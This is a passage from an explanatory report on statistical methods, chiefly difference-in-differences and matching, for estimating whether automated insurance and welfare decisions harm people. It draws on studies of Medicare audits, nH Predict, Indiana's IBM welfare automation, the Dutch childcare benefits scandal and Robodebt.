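The 1.5-point figure may partly reflect reverse causation, because going back to hospital ends a nursing facility stay. Werner and colleagues therefore also analyzed only the patients who did not go straight from the facility to a hospital. Over the 30 days after those patients left, each day lost was associated with a rise of 0.9 points.

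The comparison has two other weaknesses. Patients who have used more days have had more recent care and may be sicker, and the groups did differ somewhat in illness and past spending. The researchers adjusted for this and found similar results among patients with at least a month between stays. The sample also included only patients who left by day 40 of the benefit period. Someone who arrived on day 35 was counted only if she left within a few days, so part of the link between days used and shorter stays would appear even without a copayment. The results were consistent among patients who left between days 16 and 25, but this narrower range makes the problem worse. The harm is plausible, but its size is much less certain than the reported margin of 1.4 to 1.6 points suggests.

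The study is still relevant to coverage denials, because an insurer that ends coverage also makes the patient pay for each further day. But the bill is larger and starts on a date that the insurer chooses. Multiplying 1.5 points by ten for a stay that an insurer cut by ten days would be a mistake, because the study estimates the effect of small changes among people who left because of the copayment.

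### A payment jump in long-term care hospitals

Long-term care hospitals treat patients who are usually sicker than those in nursing facilities, and about 30% die within 90 days of arriving. From 2007 to 2012, Medicare paid these hospitals by the day until a patient's stay reached a threshold, then a lump sum of about $13,500 and nothing for later days. Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney (2018), in *Provider Incentives and Healthcare Costs*, found that the share of patients who left each day rose from 2% to 9% on the day of the lump sum. There was no such spike from 2000 to 2002, when Medicare paid only by the day.

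Because hospitals were evidently timing discharges to collect the payment, discharges clustered on the threshold day. Patients who left that day were healthier than those who had left earlier, so comparing the two groups would have repeated the usual confounding. The researchers instead followed all admitted patients, including after discharge, and looked for a jump in deaths on the threshold day. They found none. The daily death rate was about 0.6%, and their estimate ruled out a rise of more than 0.05 percentage points.

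Harm might also build up gradually, so the researchers ran a second test. Medicare recalculates the threshold for each diagnosis every year, usually moving it by no more than a day. Moving it one day later lengthened the average stay by 0.3 days. The estimated effect of each extra hospital day on 90-day deaths ranged from a 4.3% reduction to a 1.8% increase. The changing threshold helped the researchers here because Medicare's rules set it for each diagnosis and year.

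Einav and colleagues could not rule out harm to particular types of patients or harm other than death. For example, they could not compare infections, because these are recorded in hospitals but not in patients' homes. The patients who left because of the payment were relatively healthy, and most went on to receive care elsewhere, often in a nursing facility. Their experience is therefore a poor guide to what happens to someone who goes home because an insurer has stopped paying.

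An investigator could adapt the design to nH Predict, since its predicted discharge dates also differ from patient to patient. The investigator would line up all patients, including those who had already left, by the number of days before or after their predicted date, and look for a jump in returns to hospital. A jump would be good evidence of harm, because the risk of relapse should otherwise change smoothly. Finding no jump would be weaker evidence of safety, since a patient who goes home too early might fall three weeks later.

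### Medicare audits and the two-midnight rule

In 2011 Medicare began letting private auditing firms reclaim money from hospitals for admissions that the firms judged unnecessary. The firms kept 9% to 12.5% of what they reclaimed. They used their own algorithms to flag claims, and a nurse or medical coder then usually reviewed the records. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) uses two methods to study the effects on hospitals and patients.

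The first study used the borders between the firms' territories, where audit rates changed sharply. Shi compared 510 hospitals with neighbors across the border, before and after 2011. Where the share of admissions audited in 2011 was one percentage point higher, hospitals admitted 1.9% fewer patients by 2012, and stays of two days or less fell by 4.6%. Admissions did not recover when Medicare scaled the audits back. About 89% of the savings came from admissions that hospitals no longer made, and 11% from reclaimed payments. Counting audited claims would therefore miss most of the effect, much as counting denials misses patients whose doctors never ask for approval.

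The second used a 2013 rule that barred audits of stays crossing two midnights, counted from the patient's arrival in the emergency department. A patient who arrives at 12:30 a.m. is less likely to reach a second midnight than one who arrives an hour earlier, so hospitals faced a higher risk of an audit for admitting the later patient. Shi examined Medicare patients who arrived at Florida hospitals between 9 p.m. and 3 a.m.

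In 2013, before the rule, patients who arrived after midnight had more chronic conditions than those who arrived before it (an average of 4.2 versus 4.0), and hospitals admitted them slightly more often. Simply comparing the two groups would have failed the check on earlier characteristics, so Shi compared how they changed once the rule took effect, a design called difference-in-differences. Hospitals might also have recorded later arrivals as coming before midnight, but the share of arrivals in the hour before midnight did not rise.

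After the rule began, hospitals became 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit patients who arrived after midnight and 0.7 points more likely to place them under observation, which Medicare pays for as outpatient care. The share of patients who returned to a hospital within 30 days did not rise. Shi also divided patients into ten groups by predicted severity. Admissions fell most in the fifth group, by 5 points (about a quarter), and returns to hospital did not detectably rise in any group.

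The Florida data do not include deaths, and a 30-day return is a rough measure of health. More importantly, patients who lost an admission generally stayed in the hospital under observation, and hospitals sent no more people straight home than before. The finding is good evidence that hospitals could avoid some admissions without causing more return visits, but much weaker evidence about patients who lose nursing facility coverage and leave without replacement care.

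## Comparing places before and after a rule starts or stops

Difference-in-differences, the design Shi used for the Florida patients, compares how two groups change. It requires a rule that starts or stops in one place while the rules in a similar place stay the same, but no lottery or cut-off. Such situations are common because states, insurers and contractors change their rules at different times.

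### Subtracting the change that would have happened anyway

In this invented example, an insurer starts using a decision rule to end nursing facility coverage in one state and changes nothing in another. The table gives the share of patients who return to hospital within 30 days.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the new rule | 15.0% | 17.0% | +2.0 points |
| State without it | 13.0% | 13.8% | +0.8 points |
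| Gap between the states | 2.0 points | 3.2 points | +1.2 points |

Comparing the two states in the second year would blame the rule for 3.2 points, but 2.0 of those were there before it started. Comparing the first state with its own past would blame the rule for 2.0 points, although returns also rose where the insurer changed nothing. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

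(17.0 − 15.0) − (13.8 − 13.0) = 1.2

If the first state had kept its old practice, its rate would presumably have risen by 0.8 points to 15.8%, matching the second state's increase. The actual rate was 1.2 points higher.

This is the average effect on all the insurer's nursing facility patients in the state, including those who kept their coverage. If the rule also led the insurer to cut short 10 more stays out of every 100, the ratio estimator gives an extra risk of 12 percentage points per shortened stay, under the same conditions as before.

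The estimate combines four averages, each with its own random error. With 10,000 patients in each average, the estimate's margin of error is about 1.4 points either way, so the 1.2-point result could be due to chance. More patients would shrink that margin, but the comparison would still cover only two states. If a large home-care agency in the first state had closed that year, the resulting returns to hospital would look like an effect of the rule.

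The same arithmetic applies to the denial rates that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations collected from UnitedHealthcare. From 2019 to 2022, the denial rate rose 14.0 percentage points for post-acute care and 0.3 points for all services, a difference of 13.7 points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected all the company's reviews, but not the effect of other changes the company made only to post-acute reviews.

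### Checking that the places were on the same path

The calculation relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both places if the rule had never started. The two places can start at different levels. Nobody can prove the assumption, because nobody can observe the first state without the rule after the rule has started. But data from earlier years can make it more or less believable. Here are two possible histories for the invented states, with the gap between them in percentage points:

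| History | Three years before | Two years before | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gap | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Widening gap | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

If the gap was steady before the rule started, the rule is a plausible cause of the 1.2-point increase. If the gap was already widening by 0.6 points a year, it would have reached about 2.6 points without the rule, which leaves 0.6 points that the rule might explain.

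Finding no difference in earlier trends, as researchers often report, is weak reassurance when the data are noisy. With 10,000 patients per state per year, the margin of error on each yearly change in the gap is again about 1.4 points, so one year's change could not reveal a drift of 0.6 points.

It also helps to look at people the rule could not have affected. In the example, patients in traditional Medicare live in the same two states and use the same hospitals, but the insurer does not review their stays. If their returns to hospital also rose more in the first state, something other than the rule was probably responsible.

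The reason a rule starts at a particular place and time also matters. An insurer may introduce a rule where stays have recently been longest. If those stays were long partly by chance, they would have shortened the next year anyway, and the shortening would be wrongly attributed to the rule. Doctors who know that a rule is coming may also bring treatments forward, which raises the number of treatments just before the start date and lowers it just after. Leaving out a few months on either side of that date reduces this second problem.

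### New Hampshire's limit of three prescriptions

The clearest evidence that a coverage rule harmed patients comes from a simple limit in New Hampshire's Medicaid program, which in the early 1980s paid for no more than three prescriptions per patient per month. The program dropped the limit after 11 months. *Effects of Medicaid Drug-Payment Limits on Admission to Hospitals and Nursing Homes* (Soumerai, Ross-Degnan and colleagues, 1991) analyzed 36 months of Medicaid claims from New Hampshire and from New Jersey, which had no such limit. The study followed 411 people in New Hampshire and 1,375 similar people in New Jersey. All were 60 or older and had been taking at least three drugs a month, including at least one for certain chronic diseases.

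Under the limit, New Hampshire patients' use of the study drugs fell by 35%. Their risk of entering a nursing home was 1.8 times that of the New Jersey patients (margin of error 1.2 to 2.6). Among those who had regularly taken three or more of the study drugs, the ratio was 2.2. After the limit ended, drug use returned almost to its earlier level and the extra risk disappeared.

The comparison is persuasive because it covers both the start and the end of the limit. Any other cause would have to begin in New Hampshire around the time of the limit, not affect New Jersey, and end when the limit did. The effect was also larger in the patients who stood to lose the most drugs. The size of the effect is less certain, because the New Hampshire group was small and the margin of error ranges from a modest increase to more than a doubling.

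It is also unclear how much of the increase came from worsening health. Some patients may have entered a nursing home because they became sicker, and others because the limit did not apply there and their drugs would be paid for. Hospital admissions did not rise detectably, which fits the second explanation somewhat better. Either way, the limit probably caused people to leave their homes, and most of those who entered a nursing home did not return. After the limit ended, the rate of new admissions returned to normal, but the harm to people already admitted continued. An investigator who looks only at rates after a rule ends would miss this.

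In a 1994 study of Medicaid patients with schizophrenia, Soumerai and colleagues found that the same limit cut the use of psychiatric drugs and raised the use of mental health clinics and emergency mental health care. The extra care cost about 17 times what Medicaid saved on the patients' drugs.

Ending a rule rarely restores the conditions that existed before it. New Hampshire replaced its limit with a $1 charge per prescription. Insurers today may make similar substitutions. They report an 11% reduction in prior authorization since their 2025 pledge to reduce it, but AcademyHealth notes that early analyses of hospital billing data show claim denials rising at the same time. If insurers are replacing prior authorization with claim denials, a study of patients after an insurer drops prior authorization would measure the effect of exchanging one kind of review for another.

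### When places adopt a rule at different times

New Hampshire's limit started on one date. Other rules spread in stages, as when Indiana automated its welfare applications in some counties before others. For years, researchers usually analyzed such cases with a single regression that adjusted for each place and each period and included a term for whether the rule was in force. That term was meant to estimate the rule's effect.

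Comparing places before and after a rule starts or stops can give a badly wrong estimate if the rule's effect changes over time. In an invented example, 10% of patients in every state would return to hospital without the rule. The rule adds 1 percentage point in its first year and 3 percentage points in its second.

| State | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts the rule in year 2 | 10% | 11% | 13% |
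| Adopts the rule in year 3 | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Never adopts it | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The three effects in the table are 1, 3 and 1, which average about 1.7 points. The regression gives 1.0, or exactly zero if the investigator has no data on the state that never adopts the rule.

The error comes from using the early state as a comparison for the late one. Between years 2 and 3, returns rose by 1 point in the late state and by 2 points in the early state. Subtracting gives −1, as if the rule had protected patients, but the early state's rate was rising because of the rule. With only these two states, the regression averages the −1 with the correct +1 from the year before. *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) shows that the regression is always a weighted average of such two-by-two comparisons, including the faulty ones. This error can affect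 studies of coverage denials if the harm from missed care accumulates.

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, solve the problem by never using a place that already has the rule as a comparison. They group places by the period *g* in which they adopted the rule. For each group and each later period *t*, they calculate:

effect(*g*, *t*) = average change in places that adopted in period *g* − average change in places that had not adopted by period *t*

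Both changes run from the period just before *g* to period *t*. In the example, this gives the true effects, which are 1 point for the early state in year 2, 3 points for the early state in year 3, and 1 point for the late state in year 3. The investigator can then average these effects in whatever way answers the question. Averaging by time since adoption gives 1 point in the first year and 3 in the second, which shows that the harm is growing.

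The method still relies on parallel trends, and it needs places that have not adopted the rule. Once every insurer has bought the same tool, no comparison group is left for the later years.

### Stricter contractors in traditional Medicare

*Administrative Burden and Consolidation in Health Care* (League, 2023) uses a related method to study the private contractors that decide which doctors' claims traditional Medicare pays. Each contractor covers a territory. Between 1999 and 2017 the government cut the number of contracts from 58 to 12, and territories passed from one contractor to another 59 times. Contractors denied 6.4% of claims on average. After adjusting for differences between territories, the strictest contractor's denial rate was 5.4 percentage points higher than the most lenient contractor's.

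For each handover, League built a separate data set containing the territory that changed contractors and the territories that kept the same contractor from 18 months before the handover to 18 months after. League then combined these data sets, which avoids using recently changed territories as comparisons.

Across all handovers, the denial rate jumped by about 0.6 points on average in the month the new contractor took over, and the jump faded within six months. The rate rose even when the new contractor was more lenient, probably because doctors had to learn new billing rules. League therefore compared moves to a stricter contractor with moves to a more lenient one, so that the disruption common to both would cancel out. A study of an insurer's switch to NaviHealth would face the same problem, since the first months would mix the effects of new software with those of a new contractor.

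Eighteen months after territories moved to stricter contractors, the denial rate was 1.24 percentage points higher, an increase of nearly 20%. Trends before the moves did not differ. League also checked whether stricter contractors had tended to take over territories with unusually low denial rates, which might have risen anyway, and found no sign of it.

Medicare's spending rose by up to 4.5%, because doctors' practices invested in billing and submitted higher charges. About 0.9% of practices closed immediately, most of them with a single provider. League estimates from a model that Medicare would have saved $2.8 billion if practices had been unable to change their billing in response. An evaluation that stopped after a few months, before practices had adapted, could have reported savings that did not last.

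League found no discernible effect on deaths. That is reassuring about these denials, but they usually come after the patient has received the care. At one contractor, the six most common reasons for denial all concerned paperwork, including illegible information. The finding is therefore weak evidence about patients who lose a nursing facility bed. Patients whose doctors closed their practices might also have suffered in ways that don't show up in death rates.

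### Ambulance rides and cancer drugs

Prior authorization stops payment before care, so its effects on patients should be easier to detect. Medicare began to require approval in some states for repeated, scheduled, non-emergency ambulance rides, such as trips to and from dialysis. Researchers compared those states with similar ones that had no requirement. According to AcademyHealth, the study covered 1.7 million people. Spending on the rides fell by 77%, and total Medicare spending per person fell by 2.4%. The researchers detected no worsening in the measures of access and health they tracked.

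The two percentages are consistent if the rides made up about 3% of these patients' total costs beforehand (2.4 ÷ 77) and little of the saving was offset by higher spending elsewhere. A large rise in hospital stays, for example, would have reduced the total saving.

Fraud helps explain why such a large cut caused so little detectable harm. Eliason and others (2021), in *Ambulance Taxis*, studied rides to dialysis and found that prior authorization reduced spending far more than criminal and civil cases against ambulance companies did. Many of the patients did not need an ambulance and could get to dialysis another way. The results apply to services with documented overuse and a cheap substitute, but insurers use prior authorization much more widely. AcademyHealth reports that applying one large insurer's rules to traditional Medicare would have put a quarter of Medicare's spending on outpatient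 and physician services under review.

Cancer patients who are stable on a drug often have no substitute for it. In Kyle and Keating's study, new authorization requirements delayed refills and made the odds that patients stopped filling the prescription within four months seven times as high. If 2 in 100 patients would have stopped anyway, about 12 or 13 in 100 would stop under the new requirements. The study is better evidence than the surveys because it did not rely on patients or doctors to judge what caused the interruption. But it measured missed drugs, so an investigator would still need evidence on how much such a gap shortens life.

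### The study of nH Predict

A peer-reviewed study has applied an outcome test to nH Predict itself. Dinerstein (2026), in *The AIgorithm That Said No*, a commentary on the class action, summarizes its findings:

| Outcome | Reported change with the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Coverage of post-acute care | Down 13% |
| Chance of going to a nursing facility after hospital | No significant change |
| Stays longer than 30 days | Down 7.1 percentage points, or 56% |
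| Deaths and returns to hospital | No rise |

Dinerstein's summary leaves out the study's design, the years it covered and its margins of error. Readers therefore can't tell from it how well the study separated the algorithm's effects from those of other changes, so the figures deserve less weight than those from New Hampshire or from League.

The pattern is still plausible. NaviHealth's coordinators used the tool to schedule reviews of patients already in a facility, and the evidence suggests that the tool was not the main cause of refused admissions. One would therefore expect it to affect the length of stays but have little effect on admissions. The two figures for long stays imply that they fell from about 12.7% of all stays to 5.6%, or 71 fewer per 1,000.

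A stay that would otherwise have been long may have ended well before day 30. Frances Walter's insurer stopped paying on day 17, and a judge later found that it owed her for more than three further weeks. If she had left when the payments stopped, the count of long stays would have been one lower.

Coverage fell more at for-profit facilities. Dinerstein takes this as a sign that the algorithm identified days that facilities had added for profit, and the study concludes that such a tool "can reduce the use of relatively low-value care". For-profit facilities do have a reason to prolong stays, but they may also have had more long stays to cut or different patients. Either could explain the larger drop even if the days were necessary. The stronger evidence for the study's conclusion is that deaths and returns to hospital did not rise.

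The study's margins of error determine how large a harm it could have missed. Its results also depend on whether patients left the facility when their coverage ended. Most of the clients Huberty described to the Senate kept the same beds and therapies and paid for them themselves. If many patients in the study did the same, losing coverage would reduce their savings but not change their health. Counting deaths and returns to hospital also misses falls treated at home, lost mobility, and the strain on a spouse who takes over the nursing.

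NaviHealth's website advertised a "predictive technology and decision support platform" that would cut plans' costs, KFF Health News reported. Insurers that hired the company got case managers, physician reviewers and performance targets along with the software, so a comparison of insurers before and after they hired NaviHealth would measure the combined effect of all of these. That would help an insurer decide whether to hire the company, but it would not show a regulator whether the same reviewers would do better without the score. The result could also differ between years if managers came to treat the predictions as targets.

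The choice of records can also distort such a study. Medicare Advantage plans send the government records of the care their members receive, but the records are incomplete. Yun and Kosar (2024), in *Examining the Completeness of Medicare Advantage Encounter Data for Measuring Post-Acute Care*, checked them against the assessments that nursing facilities complete when a patient arrives. Plans had a matching record for 75% of these admissions in 2016 and about 82% in 2019. Suppose that one plan's true number of stays fell by 13% while the share it recorded rose from 75% to 82%. Its recorded stays would fall by only 5%, since 0.87 × 82 ÷ 75 is about 0.95. Difference-in-differences removes this error only if recording improved equally in the comparison plans, and Yun and Kosar found that completeness differed substantially between plan contracts. The facilities' assessments are a safer way to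 count stays.

Two other studies found that patients with less post-acute care, or less intensive care, did no worse in the short run. One, described in Healthcare Dive, followed Ohio state retirees after a 2016 policy change released them from a mandatory Medicare Advantage plan. Compared with other enrollees in the state, their use of inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, which provide more intensive care, rose by 9.7 percentage points, and their use of nursing facilities and home care fell. Deaths and returns to hospital within 30 days did not change, though the researchers called for work on longer-term effects. Leaving a plan also changes a person's doctors and charges, so the study does not isolate the effect of the authorization rules.

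The other is *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries*, which covered 7.3 million people. Medicare Advantage patients had fewer days of post-acute care than traditional Medicare patients, similar death rates and slightly greater gains in function. Because people choose between the two kinds of coverage, this is weaker evidence of cause than the Ohio comparison. Together with the nH Predict study, these results make it unlikely that shorter stays caused a large average rise in deaths, but shorter stays could still have seriously harmed a minority of patients.

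### WISeR, a trial with borders and a start date

In January 2026 Medicare began a trial that will give researchers a better comparison than most of those above. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) trial brings technology-assisted prior authorization to traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI and other software to review requests, and licensed clinicians make any denials. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, whereas the claims contractors in League's study had no direct financial reason to deny.

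The trial covers selected services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as epidural steroid injections, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, and skin substitutes (bandage-like products for wounds). Traditional Medicare's spending on skin substitutes grew from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024. AcademyHealth reports that Medicare Advantage plans, which restricted the products, spent about 93% less on clinically similar patients.

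The trial has comparison states and a six-year evaluation. Its first months can show how many requests the companies refuse, but it will take longer to learn whether patients' wounds healed or their pain worsened. The evaluators should count everyone in the six states who has a relevant condition, such as a chronic wound, whether or not a doctor requested the product. Some doctors stop making requests when a rule starts, so the group of patients with requests changes.

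All six states began together, which avoids the problem of early and late adopters. An evaluator can also compare counties on either side of a state line, much as Shi compared hospitals across the borders of auditors' territories. Patients near the line have similar doctors, incomes and weather, which makes parallel trends more believable. Some Ohio patients will have their procedures in Kentucky. Grouping patients by where they live rather than where they are treated keeps these crossings from distorting the comparison, though it makes the estimated effect somewhat smaller. Contractors differ in how often they deny claims, so the best neighboring counties to compare are those whose claims go to the same contractor.

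Skin substitutes will be hard to study because Medicare also introduced a much lower flat payment for most of them nationwide in January 2026. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the resulting savings to WISeR, and subtracting the change in the comparison states might not remove them all. Suppose that spending per person was $100 in the trial states and $60 in the comparison states, and that the new payment cuts both by 90%. Spending would fall by $90 in the trial states and $54 in the comparison states, so difference-in-differences would show $36 of savings from the trial even if it had no effect. Comparing percentage changes would correctly give zero, but only because the price cut had the same proportional effect in both groups. An evaluator should calculate the effect both ways and be wary if the answers differ.

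With only six trial states, evaluators also need to know how often such a result would arise by chance. They can repeat the calculation for sets of six states that had no trial, as Chandra and colleagues did with populations that the drug budget rule didn't cover. If many of those sets show changes as large as the real one, the trial's result is weak evidence.

Medicare's six-state trial mainly tests AI-assisted review against no review, because the comparison states mostly have no prior authorization for these services. If patients in the six states fare worse, even a clean estimate would not show whether the cause was the software, the companies' incentive to deny, or the delay that any review brings. To isolate the software's effect, Medicare would have to send a random share of requests in the same states to clinicians who work without it.

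## Evidence from automated welfare systems

Researchers and official inquiries have closely examined three failures of automated government welfare systems. In Indiana, economists compared counties that automated with those that did not. Dutch statisticians compared families that the tax office had wrongly pursued with similar families. In Australia, a public inquiry questioned witnesses and read files.

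### Indiana's call centers

In December 2006 Indiana awarded IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to process applications and renewals for Medicaid, food aid (SNAP) and cash aid for poor families with children (TANF). People would use a website or a call center instead of dealing with a caseworker in their county office. The state still made the final eligibility decisions.

IBM's system reached 12 Indiana counties in October 2007, another 27 in March 2008 and another 20 in May 2008. It performed so badly that the state halted the expansion in January 2009, leaving 33 of the 92 counties on the old system. In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer (2023) measured the system's effect by comparing the two groups of counties with difference-in-differences, using records of nearly 3 million recipients. They left out the two most populous counties because none of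 the automated counties resembled them. The automated counties were poorer and more rural than the rest, but SNAP enrollment in the two groups had moved in parallel for 18 years. Because the rollout took seven months, comparisons between early and late adopters had little influence on the estimates, and newer methods that avoid those comparisons gave similar results.

| Program | How often people had to renew | Enrollment a year after automation | Enrollment six years after automation |
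|---|---|---|---|
| TANF | Every 6 months | Down 24% | No difference |
| SNAP | Every 6 to 12 months | Down 15% | Down 3% (not statistically significant) |
| Medicaid | Every 12 months | Down 4% | Down 2% |

Enrollment fell most in the programs that required people to renew most often. TANF families are also poorer, so they might have coped worse with the new system. To test this, Wu and Meyer followed people who had been in all three programs before automation. Over three years, their enrollment fell by 11.5% in TANF and 4.2% in SNAP, and hardly at all in Medicaid. Since these were the same people, the programs' procedures probably explain most of the difference.

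Medicaid enrollment fell after automation mainly because fewer people joined, not because members left noticeably faster, so a count of terminated benefits would have missed the loss. The Medicaid loss seems to have lasted longest, continuing for four years after IBM's system ended, but it is less certain than the SNAP and TANF losses. Counties in the same region adopted the system together and may have had other problems in common. When the researchers allowed for this, the Medicaid estimate was no longer statistically significant, while the early SNAP and TANF losses remained significant at the weaker 10% level.

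Automation pushed some of the neediest people off SNAP. Those who left the program in the automated counties had incomes 7.9% lower, and disability rates 5.1% higher, than the comparison with other counties would predict. Among new applicants, automation instead screened out better-off people, since those who enrolled had incomes 8.9% lower than expected. Together, the two effects left a slightly needier group on the rolls, so an auditor who looked only at current recipients would have concluded that the system was directing aid to the right people.

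The enrollment figures count everyone who lost or missed a benefit, whether or not they were entitled to it. Some probably were not, since SNAP overpayments fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country. Others clearly had a good case for keeping their benefits. The state's own lawsuit against IBM describes a woman who missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer, and who lost her benefits even though she called to explain. The study did not measure how losing benefits affected people's health or whether they had enough to eat.

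### Software or missing caseworkers

Wu and Meyer's estimates cover everything that changed when a county switched, with no separate figure for the software. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centers. A computerized queue handed out tasks, so callers reached a different person each time, and nobody guided a family through its application. Clients had to resubmit papers that the county office already held. The backlog of unprocessed documents grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. One missing document could be enough for a denial, and some call center workers recommended denials early to make their performance look more timely.

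Most of these failures concern staffing and paperwork, and some evidence from outside Indiana suggests that such problems can do lasting damage without any new software. *Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2021) found that SNAP recipients with later interview dates were more likely to miss their renewal. Most of those who dropped out for this reason soon returned, but a quarter stayed off the program for over a year.

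The timing of the recovery is also weak evidence that the loss of local casework was not the whole cause. SNAP enrollment in the automated counties began to recover at about the time the state made IBM revise its operation in 2009, before the state canceled the contract and moved decisions back to local offices. But reapplications from people who had lost benefits would have raised enrollment in any case.

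Delays, lost documents and the lack of a regular caseworker probably caused much of the harm, but nobody can say what percentage. To measure that, Indiana would have needed some counties that received the software but kept their caseworkers. A study of an insurer that hires NaviHealth has the same difficulty isolating the effect of nH Predict.

### Matching Dutch families on recorded traits

From about 2004 the Dutch tax office wrongly treated thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. It used a model that gave higher risk scores to people with low incomes, and it could reclaim a whole year's benefit because of a missing signature. Many families fell deep into debt. NL Times' *Far more children taken from homes of victims in tax office* (2022) reported that authorities had placed 2,090 children of affected parents in care since 2015.

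That count does not show how many of the children would have stayed at home without the scandal. The justice inspectorate asked Statistics Netherlands (CBS) to investigate this question. *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (CBS, 2022) covers child-protection measures (court orders that place a family under supervision or end the parents' authority). CBS could not analyze removals separately with the available data.

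Affected families were already different before the tax office pursued them. Nearly half were single-parent households, compared with 14% of other families that received the benefit, and 44% were in the poorest fifth of the country, compared with 11%. CBS dealt with this by matching, which means choosing for each affected family an unaffected one with similar recorded traits. It worked in three steps:

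1. It took the affected parents whose files officials had fully reviewed, because only those files gave a date for the first wrongful correction. After other exclusions this left 4,100 of more than 25,000 registered parents.
2. It calculated each parent's chance of being affected, called a propensity score, from ten traits such as income, education, household type and unpaid health insurance premiums.
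3. From 1.26 million other recipients, it picked the parent with the closest score who also had the same origin, the same number of children and the same starting year.

| Families with a child-protection measure | Affected | Matched | All other recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the year before | About 3% | About 3% | Under 1% |
| At any time in the three years after | About 4% | About 4% | About 1% |

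The matched comparison shows no increase, whereas a comparison with all other recipients would attribute about three extra families in every 100 to the scandal. CBS also found no effect when it looked separately at low-income families, single parents and parents with a migration background.

Matching can only balance recorded traits. The similar rates in the year before are reassuring, because a large unrecorded difference between the groups would probably have shown up then.

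### Matching on something the rule had changed

An investigator must use families' traits from before the rule acted. In an invented example, a tax office wrongly demands money from 1,000 families, which drives many of them into poverty. Courts order protection measures for 10% of poor families and 2% of the rest.

| Group of 1,000 families | Poor after the demand | With a protection measure |
|---|---|---|
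| Affected | 400 | 52 |
| Unaffected, matched on income before the demand | 100 | 28 |
| Unaffected, matched on income after the demand | 400 | 52 |

The demand caused 24 extra measures. Matching families on later income hides all of them, because it compares families that the demand made poor with families that were poor for other reasons. The same mistake is easy to make with insurance records. If a denial shortens a patient's stay and the shorter stay leads to a fall, matching denied and approved patients on length of stay would hide the harm.

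CBS avoided this by using traits from the year before each family's first wrongful correction. It acknowledges that the date of this correction is only an indication of when a family's trouble started. If the trouble started earlier, unpaid insurance premiums from the year before the correction might already be a result of the scandal. For other parents, the trouble may have started only when the office began to collect the money, and then the three-year window would miss some of the consequences.

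CBS lost most of its sample by restricting the study to reviewed files, but the restriction helped exclude families whom the tax office had not wronged. Kiddie.nl's *At least 20,000 parents received wrongful compensation in childcare benefit scandal* (2026) reports a later investigation by the newspaper NRC into payments to people who did not qualify. A study of everyone who had received compensation could have included many such families, which would have diluted any effect.

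### The dispute over the Dutch result

Statistics Netherlands (CBS) first wrote in a summary heading that being affected by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal did not raise the chance of a child-protection measure. On January 22, 2023, three members of parliament asked a parliamentary committee to hear the statistician Richard Gill, who had important reservations about the study (Kwint, Azarkan and Omtzigt, 2023, *Verzoek extra expert (prof. Richard Gill) bij gesprek over uithuisplaatsingen*). Eight days later CBS changed that heading and two in its news release. The new wording was that CBS had found no evidence that being affected led, on average, to more measures (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, *Addendum bij brief Bevindingen Inspectie JenV onderzoek naar kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire en jeugdbescherming*). The inspectorate, which had repeated the stronger claim, adopted the new wording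 too.

The correction matters because the study could have missed a fair number of cases. With 4,100 families on each side and a rate of about 4%, chance can move the difference by roughly 0.85 percentage points either way, which is about 35 families. The same share of all 25,000 registered parents would be more than 200 families. CBS also had no data on how much each family had to repay, and a demand for €50,000 may do harm that a demand for €1,500 does not.

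Other investigators started from the removals. Benito Walker, a member of the commission that wrote *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), told Leiden University (2025) that the removals would probably not have happened if someone had stabilized the effects of the scandal earlier. The commission traced a path from debt to stress, lost jobs and quarrels between partners. Walker's counterfactual judgment is plausible for families whose lives were stable before the scandal. But the commission studied families that had lost their children, so its work cannot show how many similar families without such debts would have lost theirs.

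The Dutch judiciary examined its own rulings and found that money problems were never the only reason for a child's removal from home, the legal news site Advocatie reported. If debt led to quarrels and depression, a judge would have cited those problems, so the finding does not rule out debt as the underlying cause. The researchers conceded that rulings alone give a limited picture.

Walker's conclusion and the CBS result can both be right, because the scandal could have caused some families to lose their children without raising the average enough for CBS to detect it.

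### Robodebt's unlawful debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover welfare overpayments. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, and relied on income averaging, which spreads a person's yearly income evenly over the year. For example, someone might earn A$26,000 in six months of work and then live on benefits for six months with no earnings. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 of income every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The system would then treat her as having underreported her income and bill her.

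Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel testimony, reported on it in July 2023. The commission could establish that the debts were unlawful without a comparison group, because calculating them by averaging income contravened the Social Security Act regardless of who was billed. The amount each person should have owed can also be calculated from their payslips for the fortnights in question. Some people may have owed something, even though the debts raised against them were unlawful.

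The evidence on distress came largely from witnesses. Ms Preston, a staff member whose caseload doubled, testified that she saw customers become "increasingly hopeless", Shepparton News reported. Senior executives dismissed her concerns. Other people took out loans or drew down their retirement savings to pay, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. When someone borrows to pay a particular bill, there is little doubt about why they borrowed. Like complaints, testimony cannot show what share of recipients suffered.

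### What the inquiry could say about deaths

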